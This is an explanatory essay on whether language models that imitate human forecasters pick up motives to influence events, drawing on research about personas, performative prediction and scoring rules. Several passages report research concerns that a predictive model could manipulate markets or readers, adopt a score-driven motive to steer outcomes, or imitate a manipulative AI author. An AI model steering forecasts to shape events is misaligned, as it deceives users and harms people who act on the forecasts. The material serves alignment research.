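# The forecasters that language models imitate, and whether they try to influence events

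## Language models as imitators of forecasters

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on language models, and people ask these chatbots to predict things like whether a government will fall, the oil price in June, or next year's inflation. The models learned to answer from text that people wrote, which includes many forecasts. Some of the forecasters only wanted to be right, while others published a number partly to influence what readers did. A model that learned from all of them may have picked up the habit of making forecasts to influence readers. Researchers have hardly tested this directly, so the argument for it rests largely on what they know about language models in general and about human forecasters.

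### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust it to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model has no special tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it continues the kind of document in which that question might appear, so it might produce an answer or more exam questions.

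Predicting text well takes knowledge of what the text is about. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, whose next digits a model can predict only if it has learned to multiply. They also gave the base model underneath Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which required some representation of his ambitions. They use "persona" to mean the author or character, real or invented, whose text the model is producing.

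Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a specialised forecaster. To make an assistant, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust it towards lines they judge helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that the model still produces a persona after this training, though a much more specific one.

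### The prompt as evidence about an author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example involving a prediction. An early GPT-3 model received a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects the two to fall at the same rate. When the prompt made Pat someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that Pat is wrong. The model had the physics available both times, but the prompt changed whose prediction it wrote.

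Andreas also built a toy world to show how a model can learn this without anyone labelling the authors. In it, three types of author write an encyclopedia. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types another, and O-types everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. Setting that state to the average for A-type articles made the network produce A-type text 89% of the time. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, and so does the network's output as a whole, but each article is consistent with one author type because the network in effect infers which type is writing.

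Andreas sketches how authors' beliefs and desires shape what they write. An author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I based on both, then produces an utterance U to carry it out. A language model is trained only on U. If D has any influence on a forecaster's U, the published number is not simply a report of B, and a model that learns to predict such numbers also learns that influence.

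The toy authors had no desires, so the encyclopedia experiment does not test that step. An older experiment that Andreas recounts comes closer to testing it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low changed whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews. So a text predictor can learn the attitude an author means to convey and reproduce it on demand. It is an extrapolation to suppose that the same happens with an author's wish to move a market.

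Conditioning means narrowing what a model predicts with a prompt, a source label (such as the web domain a text came from) or further training. The next section works through the probability arithmetic of how the clues in a prompt combine to favour one author over another.

### The model and its characters

The simulator view, which took shape in 2022, generalises from cases like these. It holds that a language model produces text by modelling the process or author likely to have written it, and it distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. Its supporters compare the model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, the result reflects the student's knowledge, even though physics governed every movement of the pen. Similarly, a foolish answer from a language model may reflect the persona that the prompt called up, and a different prompt may get a better answer.

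A language model can write a character with goals that the model lacks, because pre-training only scores each of the model's guesses against a token already in the text. Nobody acts on the guess, and later events don't affect the score. Pre-training therefore gives the model no reason to prefer one future to another, but it does reward the model for learning how people with such preferences write about the future. For example, a base model can imitate either candidate's campaign manager in an election, and it will predict that candidate's victory with equal confidence in both cases.

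### What the camera would show

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the same training by comparing a language model to a program that predicts what a security camera will record. The program has to model the room outside the frame, because a thief may walk in from there, and the camera itself, because the thief may put a screen in front of the lens. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data, in which people write online about what happens and software collects and filters the pages.

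On this account, a model that simulated only an author would predict badly, because what people write depends on their surroundings. Knowing an economics writer's politics helps to predict next month's column, but so does knowing what prices are doing. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant parts of the world more coarsely.

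The camera account differs from the simulator view mostly in emphasis, and the essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* treats the two as isomorphic. Still, the camera account shows a limit on what a prompt can do. A user can condition a model only on what the camera could have recorded, which includes a page that presents its forecast as honest but not the honesty of the forecast itself. Hubinger and colleagues encountered this limit when they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote a hedged essay saying that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, it announced a full solution. They could not tell whether the new label had produced the model's best attempt or just a bolder claim.

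Asking for a document from the future, such as the official inflation release of two Januaries from now, does not obviously help either. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models would write a present-day text made to look like a future one. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when instructed otherwise, and a related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. They called this evidence preliminary, and the models are now several generations old. If the pattern persists, a request for next year's official figure returns some present-day author's guess at it.

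In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) objects to describing language models as imitators or simulators at all, arguing that predicting everyone's text is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. For example, a person can write down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but anyone predicting that text has to factor the product. In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that the essay was aimed at people who thought that copying human text must limit a model to human ability. Critics there replied that one can infer little about what a given model has learned from what its training objective would reward in the limit.

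The objection raises a problem for forecasting whichever side is right about the limit. A model writing as a pundit may be able to make a better estimate than the pundit's, but pre-training rewards it only for matching what the pundit would write.

### Forecasts that change events

Some predictions change what they predict. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, after the philosophers' term for sentences such as "I apologise", which do something instead of describing it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples. A navigation app shows the fastest route home from a concert, and the route jams because everyone takes it. A bank predicts that a customer will default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which pupils will not graduate so that they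 can help those pupils and make the prediction wrong.

As the navigation app example shows, a forecast can move events without anyone intending it. A forecast is strategic when its author, wanting a particular effect, publishes something other than what they believe. Steering is a slightly broader term for shifting a forecast, or the reasoning given for it, in a direction that pushes the event towards an outcome the author favours. An economist can publish a sincere number and still steer by choosing which risks to emphasise.

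The usual protection against insincere forecasts is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. The Brier score, the simplest to work out by hand, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

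Pre-training also uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, but applies it to tokens. It rewards a model for giving the right probability to the words "inflation will reach 6%" appearing in a text, regardless of whether inflation then reached 6%.

### Whose inflation forecast?

Suppose inflation is 4% and someone asks a language model to forecast next year's rate. A government statistician might write 3.5%, with a margin of error, and have little stake in how readers respond. A television pundit might say 6%, because alarm keeps people watching or because an election is coming. A central bank governor might say that inflation is returning to the 2% target, partly because firms and unions that expect 2% will settle for smaller rises in prices and wages, which helps bring inflation down to 2%. The governor may also sincerely believe the forecast. The model's training text includes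 forecasts by all these kinds of people, and the model has to imitate some forecaster when it answers.

If the model writes as the governor, the governor's reasons for choosing a low number may shape its forecast, even though the governor never saw the question and the model has no stake in the price level. The central question is how often this happens, and whether tying a model to neutral sources or to forecasters with scored records makes it rarer. Experiments have shown that models infer and reproduce authors' beliefs and expressed attitudes. Those findings and the conduct of human forecasters suggest that an author's wish to influence events also affects the model's number, but this is an inference.

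### Imitated and acquired motives

A motive is imitated if the model adopts it from the author it is imitating. The direction of an imitated motive depends on the persona, so a governor's forecast and an opposition politician's would lean different ways. The model doesn't need to anticipate that anyone will read its answer, because the slant was already in the kind of text it learned to continue.

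A model might also acquire a motive of its own from being rewarded for accuracy. The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so completely that whatever probability of a bank run it publishes becomes the true one. Publishing 70% then has an expected score of 0.21, while publishing either 95% or 5% has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and lower scores are better. A forecaster that cares only about its score therefore has a reason to make a run either very likely or very unlikely, but no reason to prefer one over the other.

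Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model's predictions could affect the events it predicts. In their example, a model predicts a fall in the stock market, its users sell, and the market falls. They point out that when a model is trained on historical text, its predictions never influence the training data, so training neither rewards nor penalises accounting for the model's influence. What the model would do once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalises. They consider manipulation a plausible danger but report no observed instance.

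The two motives need different remedies. Choosing a more disinterested author might remove the governor's slant, but it would do nothing about a model that had learned to make the world easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues consider addressing that problem by asking the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its output, though they are generally pessimistic that this would make a model ignore its influence.

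Post-training can also give a model preferences that came neither from an imitated forecaster nor from a reward for accuracy. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model likes, such as a dice problem, and one it strongly dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not answer as the Assistant. In one version it gave 88% to the side of the coin that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. The bias appeared across 50 versions, while the base model typically stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's preferences had affected how the model wrote the user's text or the model has preferences of its own. In either case, the model gave a higher probability to the outcome it preferred, although a coin toss in a story is very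 different from an inflation forecast and there was no reader to influence.

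## How a prompt selects the author of a forecast

People who ask a language model for next year's inflation rate rarely say whose forecast they want. A base model has to infer from the wording what kind of document it is continuing, and so who is likely to be writing it. Changing a few words in the prompt can be enough to shift the forecast from one a pundit would give to one a statistician would give.

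### Prediction as a weighted mixture

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, imagine training text that comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, which differ enough for a reader to tell them apart. If c is the text so far, x the next token and f a source, then

p(x | c) = Σ_f p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

The formula weights what each source would write next by the probability that the text so far came from that source, then adds the results. Castillo and colleagues point out that whoever writes the context determines the weights, p(f | c). A few sentences in the style of Reddit could make the model carry on in that style, even if the user wanted an encyclopedia entry. Their own models receive information about the coming text through a separate input, similar to the source labels described in a later section.

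Bayes' rule gives the weights. A source's prior share is the fraction of the relevant training text that it wrote. Its weight is this share times the likelihood, which is the probability that the source would have produced a text like the prompt, divided by the sum of these products over all sources.

In an example with invented numbers, pundits wrote half of the training text about future inflation, officials wrote a fifth, analysts with a financial stake wrote another fifth, and forecasters with scored records wrote the remaining tenth. A user asks for the probability that inflation will exceed 5% next December and names the official index that will settle the question. Scored forecasters routinely answer questions in that form, while the others seldom do.

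| Author | Prior share | Likelihood of the prompt | Share after the prompt | Likelihood of "markets are watching" | Share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pundit | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Official | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Interested analyst | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Scored forecaster | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives 0.010, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.040, which sum to 0.056. The scored forecaster's share is 0.040 / 0.056, or 0.71, although this author wrote only a tenth of the text.

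Now the user adds that markets are watching the forecast closely. Analysts and central bank staff often write this, but scored forecasters hardly ever do. The analyst becomes the most likely author, even though the user may only have meant to ask for care. This result uses the likelihoods in the fifth column and assumes that each author's use of the phrase doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt.

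Suppose the pundit would answer 60%, the official 5%, the analyst 40% and the scored forecaster 15%. The average answer, weighted by the prior shares, is about 40%. The resolution criteria lower it to 24%, and the remark about markets then raises it to 34%, only because they change how likely each of the four is to be writing.

A user normally sees a single answer, which the model draws at random according to its probabilities. After the first version of the prompt, that answer would be 15% about seven times in ten and 60% nearly one time in five. The model's own words also become part of the context, so if its answer opens with "Households should brace themselves", the pundit's share rises before the model reaches the number. Averaging the answers from many runs blends the authors without removing any of them.

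### Do models behave this way?

The formula is a theorem of probability and holds however we divide the training text into sources. Whether a trained network behaves as if it kept such weights has to be tested. Andreas's toy encyclopedia was one sign that it might, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on real models.

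Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with an assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They showed it up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered as, for example, a narcissist would answer them, then asked it a new question. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers shifted towards the persona slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The researchers fitted a formula in which each example adds evidence to the persona's starting log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for it divided by the probability against it). On data held out from the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

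The swing is sudden because the same evidence changes a probability more when it is near 50%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises one persona's probability from 0.1% to about 1%, which nobody would notice, but raises another's from 24% to 76%. If the same holds for forecasters, adding one sentence to a prompt near the tipping point could change which author the model imitates. This is an inference, because the main experiments used five dark or nihilistic personas, none of which made forecasts.

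### Cues that identify an author

A word helps identify an author only if some authors use it more than others. "Inflation" hardly helps, because everyone in the example writes it. A named speaker is probably the strongest cue, as with Andreas's physicist, but it leads the model to imitate the speaker's reasons for speaking as well as their knowledge. If a prompt begins "The governor told reporters", for example, the model writes what a governor would say to reporters.

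Venue and audience similarly narrow down the likely author. A bank's note to clients and a newspaper column may discuss the same figures, but their writers are different and hope for different reactions. The date matters too, because a property analyst in 2006 would have written differently from the same analyst in 2009. The precision of a number is also a clue. "Double digits" sounds like a columnist, "3.4%, with a range from 2.6% to 4.2%" sounds like an official report, and "a 37% chance" sounds like someone used to scoring their forecasts. These readings are plausible but not based on measurement.

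*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) measured how register differs between accurate and inaccurate forecasters. It compared the reasons that the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters gave for their predictions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The accurate group wrote more, averaging 69 tokens against 47, and used more numbers, expressions of uncertainty and quotations from outside sources. They also wrote more about past events, while the less accurate group wrote more about the present and future. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were more common among the better forecasters, and "it will be" was more common among the worse ones. A classifier using only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time.

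A text predictor can therefore learn from the link between wording and accuracy. However, the comparison doesn't link wording to motive, because everyone on that site had a score. An analyst with a stake in the outcome can write in the same measured style.

The wording of a question can be a cue by itself. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each answer would be truthful, using the model's internal state after it had processed the question but before it began to answer. The classifier's F1 score (a measure that counts both false alarms and misses) was about 65%. It did no better than chance on the opening instruction, which was the same every time, and did best once the model had processed the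 whole question.

Joshi and colleagues infer that the model was working out what kind of author to answer as, probably from the style of the question or from false assumptions in it. But some questions may have been harder than others, which would produce a similar pattern even if the model wasn't inferring an author. If they are right, a question like "How high will inflation soar?" makes the model more likely to answer as a pundit would.

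Current forecasting prompts supply many cues at once. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, gives the model a question, the exact criteria and source that will settle it, and a date with the instruction to "treat this as today". The prompt also asks the model to reason as a forecaster would on that date. In the worked example's terms, this text has a high likelihood under the scored forecaster and a low one under everybody else.

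The agent then searches a news archive and can read whole articles, so journalists and the people they quote write much of its context. According to Castillo and colleagues' argument, this writing also shifts the weights. A dozen columns by alarmed writers could move the agent's forecast closer to a columnist's than the facts in them justify. The size of this effect is still an open question.

### What a model falls back on

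If a prompt has no useful cues, the model weights each kind of author by its share of the training text, so the forecast follows whatever is common there. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest available estimate of what is common. It uses a classifier to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and by topic. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, news articles 9.0%, comment sections 8.3%, and a class that includes editorials and essays 6.6%. Press releases and other announcements by organisations, which probably include central banks' statements, made up 3.4%. By topic, politics made up 7.9% and finance and business 7.5%.

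Blogs and comment sections together therefore outweigh organisations' announcements by about nine to one. The classification has no category for forecasts, and most blog posts may contain none, so the ratio for forecasts could be different.

Developers also filter their data, which changes the share of each kind of text. Wettig and colleagues examined two filters, DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-fasttext raised editorials and essays from 6.6% to 11.0% and comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%, and cut organisations' announcements to 0.6%. FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, roughly halved the share of comment sections. Developers choose filters to improve test scores, but the choice probably also affects which forecasters a model imitates by default.

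Counts of forecasts themselves are cruder. *Estimating Query Difficulty for News Prediction Retrieval* (Kanhabua and Nørvåg, 2012) cites an earlier finding that nearly a third of news articles refer to future dates, and it defines a prediction as any sentence that mentions a future date. One of its examples is a statement that eurozone countries have to cut their budget deficits by next year, which is a rule, not a forecast. Another is Cisco's expectation that mobile video traffic would grow 250-fold between 2011 and 2015. Cisco sells network equipment, so it had an interest in customers believing this.

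Nobody seems to have counted the forecasts in a web corpus by type of author. The prior shares in the worked example are therefore guesses, and so is any claim that pundits wrote most of the forecasts in a model's training data.

A chatbot's dialogue format already cues the model to write as the Assistant, so by default it forecasts in whatever manner post-training gave that character. Users can override this default by asking the model to write as someone else, and the section on persona prompts describes the results.

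### A page dated next year

A language model asked for a document from next year, such as a news report of the inflation figure, may return only a present-day author's guess, partly because of what its training text contains. Such a document could be written next year by someone who has the figure, or it could have been written already, as fiction, satire or a warning. All of the training text was written before its collection ended, so any page in it that describes later events in the past tense is of the second kind. A model that has learned this will write what a present-day author would put in an article with a future date.

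A model won't necessarily learn this. Hubinger and colleagues note that training text spans many years and that developers sometimes add newer text later, so a model could reasonably allow for documents written after its first training.

The early test in which a GPT-3.5 model judged newspaper excerpts with future dates gave inconsistent results. Hubinger and colleagues found that the model could reject an article dated 2050 as inauthentic but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July and one about Democrats' success in the midterms that was dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms. Since the model missed these errors, it may have doubted future dates for many reasons, or for none.

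People who describe next year as if it had already happened are often trying to frighten or amuse their readers, or to sell them something. If a model given a future date still writes present-day text, the date could therefore select a more partisan author than a plain question would, although this is conjecture.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training. Developers could attach dates and web addresses to the text, or they could present the text in date order, so that the model always predicts text later than what it has seen. They worry that date order would mostly teach a model to predict a very short time ahead. Li and Flanigan (2024) tried a related approach in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*. Their models learned from a dated history of documents and predicted later documents better than strong baselines that ignored time.

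A model that perfectly predicted next year's text would reproduce the slant of pundits' columns as well as the facts in them, so it would be safer to ask for a statistical table than for a column. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* avoids this problem by asking for a document that someone could write now. The event comes after the stated date, the archive does not supply later articles, and a person in that position would write a forecast.

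### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more a prompt demands, the more likely a model is to infer that an AI wrote the answer. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 must have had exceptional human players, while one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Their second reason is that AI systems write a growing share of the internet.

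Both reasons fit the mixture formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems wrote 10% of the forecasts in the training text. Suppose 20% of their forecasts, but only 1% of human ones, would match a request for "an exceptionally accurate forecast". The request raises the AI share from 10% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or 69%. If AI systems had written only 0.1% of the forecasts, the same request would have raised their share to 2%.

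A model may also draw this inference from its own output. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they put "This article was written by" at the top instead, it named "Sophia" as the author. They mention three possible explanations. The model may have recognised the essay as machine-written by the time it reached the end. A byline at the foot of an article may suggest an AI author, or the model's training as an assistant may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

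There is newer evidence that models can recognise their own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model wrote texts under various personas and then judged, again under various personas, whether it had written them. When the same persona wrote and judged a text, the model gave an average probability of 0.78 that it had written it, and each persona recognised its own text best. The paper explains this by proposing that the model implicitly compares two hypotheses, that it wrote the text and that someone else did.

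An AI author might have aims, and so might use a forecast to influence events. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model asked for something beyond human ability would write what it expects a very capable AI to write, and that this AI could be one that wants to manipulate its readers. The model would only need an idea of such an AI, just as a person can try to act like one. It wouldn't need to be that capable itself or to have read anything by such an AI. They had no experiment showing this, for forecasts or anything else.

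They also suggest asking for less, within the range of what people could plausibly produce. For a forecast, that means asking what a careful person with a good record would say, not for the best forecast anyone could make. A more ordinary reason to avoid superlatives is that sellers of investment newsletters promise exceptional accuracy, while careful forecasters seldom do. But modest wording can't make an AI author unlikely when the rest of the prompt points to one. The *Forecast-Dojo* prompt lists a search function and a Python interpreter that stops after ten seconds, and few human forecasters have received instructions like those.

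## How a wish to influence events changes a forecast

A forecaster's motives affect an imitator only if they change the published forecast. People publish forecasts that differ from their beliefs for at least three reasons: to look skilled, to influence the event, and to commit themselves to an action. A language model could copy forecasts shaped by any of these motives, but only trying to influence the event is steering in the strict sense.

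### Looking able, moving the event, making a promise

Wanting to look accurate can make a forecaster publish a less accurate forecast. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) explains how. Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2% and an economist's own research points to 4%. The economist trusts both equally and so expects 3%. If the economist publishes 3%, readers who know how economists weigh evidence can work out that the research pointed to 4%, and will later compare that 4% with the actual rate. Since the economist expects the actual rate to be 3%, they would rather have readers think the research pointed to 3%. Publishing 2.5% gives that impression, so the economist has a reason to stay close to the consensus.

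Contests have the opposite effect. If the winners share a prize, a forecaster who is right wins more when fewer others are right, so forecasters exaggerate how their predictions differ from everyone else's.

Neither motive raises or lowers forecasts on average, because the direction in which economists shade their forecasts depends on whether their research points above or below the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues get a consistent slant only when they add a reward for seeming optimistic or pessimistic. This reward pushes all the forecasts the same way and affects well-informed forecasters more. A consistent slant is therefore better evidence of a wish to influence readers than timid or bold forecasts are, although honest error can also produce one.

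A chief executive who privately expects a factory to open in August might announce June as a commitment, so that the firm works faster to avoid the embarrassment of missing the date. The announcement is close to a promise, even if it sounds like a prediction. It changes the event through what the firm does next, whereas steering works through what readers believe. A central banker's statement may do both. A language model that copies the June date can't make the firm work faster, so the date is only an optimistic guess when the model gives it.

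### Influence without intent

A forecast can also change an event when its author has none of these motives, as with the navigation app that causes a traffic jam. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can fulfil itself by leading doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Other models estimate which patients will soon be back in hospital, and extra care for those patients then keeps them out, making the forecast wrong.

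In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting is impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied by asking whether a public forecast, which unlike a private one can affect events, could allow for its own effect (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

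A public forecast can still be correct after people react to it, provided the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast at that point is self-consistent, meaning it is correct once people have reacted to it.

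### An author who wants low inflation

Suppose inflation would be 4% if nobody published a forecast, and that a trusted forecast pulls it halfway towards the published number because firms and unions set prices and wages accordingly. If the forecast is r, inflation will be

x = 4 + 0.5(r − 4) = 2 + 0.5r

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses an equation of the same form for probabilities that drift towards a forecast.

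A self-consistent forecast must satisfy r = 2 + 0.5r, which gives r = 4. An author who cares only about accuracy publishes 4%, and inflation is 4%.

Another author also wants to keep inflation near 2%. This author puts weight w on that aim and 1 − w on accuracy, and chooses r to minimise

(1 − w)(r − x)² + w(x − 2)²

Since x = 2 + 0.5r, the forecast error r − x equals 0.5(r − 4), and the distance from the target, x − 2, equals 0.5r. The expression becomes

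0.25[(1 − w)(r − 4)² + wr²]

It is smallest where its slope with respect to r is zero:

(1 − w)(r − 4) + wr = 0, which gives r = 4(1 − w)

With w = 0.25, the author publishes 3% and inflation is 3.5%. The author accepts an error of half a point to make inflation half a point lower.

| Weight on low inflation (w) | Published forecast | Resulting inflation | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
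| 0 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

In the last row, the author doesn't care about accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) treats forecasting and steering as separate objectives. It includes a similar case, in which the loss doesn't include the prediction and the only aim is to influence the outcome.

The calculation assumes that readers keep trusting the author. If inflation came in half a point above the forecast every year, readers would presumably correct for it. In the models of Marinovic and colleagues, an observer who fully understands a forecaster's incentives can work out the honest forecast from the published one. Steering therefore works best on readers who don't know who made the forecast or what that author wants. People who ask a chatbot for a forecast often know neither.

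### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Now suppose that a higher forecast lowers the outcome:

x = 2 − 0.5r

For example, people in a city might take more care when the forecast of new infections is worse. If a forecast of 2 thousand infections a day results in 1 thousand, and a forecast of 1 thousand results in 1.5 thousand, then the self-consistent forecast r, which equals the outcome it produces, satisfies r = 2 − 0.5r, so r is about 1.33 thousand. A correct forecast therefore still exists, even though people's reactions make the naive forecast of 2 thousand wrong.

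The direction of the slant reverses, however. A health official who wants fewer infections has to publish more than 1.33, whereas the author who wanted lower inflation published less than 4%. A reader therefore needs to know how people respond to a forecast to tell from its slant which outcome the author favours. That response can also change direction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home, which makes the result closer.

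If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no correct one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. They propose forecasting separately for each policy, which here means predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions are correct whatever the policymakers decide. However, an official who dislikes distancing would still have a motive to influence the decision, and could do so by understating the benefits of distancing.

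There can also be several correct forecasts. In an example by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true one becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. An author who wants the bank to survive can publish 10%, one who has bet against its shares can publish 90%, and both will be right. Neither forecast is strategic, because each matches what its author believes will happen once it is published. But an author who chooses between them to bring about a preferred outcome is steering, and a record of accurate forecasts would not reveal it. *Revisiting the Predictability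 of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that predictions can match outcomes exactly and still lead to a poor equilibrium. A later section on scored forecasts discusses whether rewarding accuracy leads authors to self-consistent forecasts.

### A model that copies both authors

Return to the inflation example, and suppose that a language model has learned from both authors. Asked the same question many times, it answers as the strategic author 30% of the time and gives 3%. The rest of the time it answers as the author who cares only about accuracy, and gives 4%. The average is

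0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7

If the user publishes 3.7%, inflation will be 2 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 3.85%. That is 0.15 points lower than with the self-consistent forecast, although the model has no preference about inflation and the user may have none either.

To an outsider, the model would look like a single author with a weak preference for low inflation. Solving 4(1 − w) = 3.7 gives w = 0.075, which is the strategic author's w of 0.25 multiplied by that author's 30% share. From the forecast alone, the outsider can't tell whether the model always leans slightly or sometimes copies an author who leans a lot. Sampling the model repeatedly could show that it is copying different authors, if the answers cluster at 3% and 4%.

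A model may copy a strategic author's slant even when the slant serves no purpose. If the user keeps the forecast private, it can't influence inflation, so inflation is 4% and the forecast is 0.3 points too low. The strategic author would have had no reason to slant a private forecast.

All these numbers are illustrative, and how far a real model reproduces such a slant is unknown.

### What an accurate number can hide

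Readers react to a forecast's commentary as well as its number. Suppose an author publishes 3.5% with such reassuring commentary that firms and unions behave as they would after a forecast of 3%. Inflation will then be 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5%. This is the same inflation as when the strategic author published 3%, but now the published number is exactly right, so checking it against the outcome would not reveal the author's influence.

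A forecaster can try to influence events by selecting evidence. Two reports can both give a 30% chance of recession, one describing bank failures and the other strong hiring. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much selection matters when language models read company reports. They gave twelve models investor roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. Each model had to score the evidence in a company's report from −1 to +1, and the score was supposed to be neutral whatever the role. When the role also influenced which passages the model retrieved, the four roles in the main comparison shifted the score by 0.20 on average. When every role read identical passages, 69% of the shift remained on average, so most of it came from reading the same evidence differently rather than from selection.

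The scores were judgements about documents, not forecasts, and nobody traded on them. A pessimistic reading also doesn't show a wish to push the price down, since short sellers may sincerely believe it. The experiment shows that a role can affect a supposedly neutral judgement, but not whether the model is imitating a belief or an aim.

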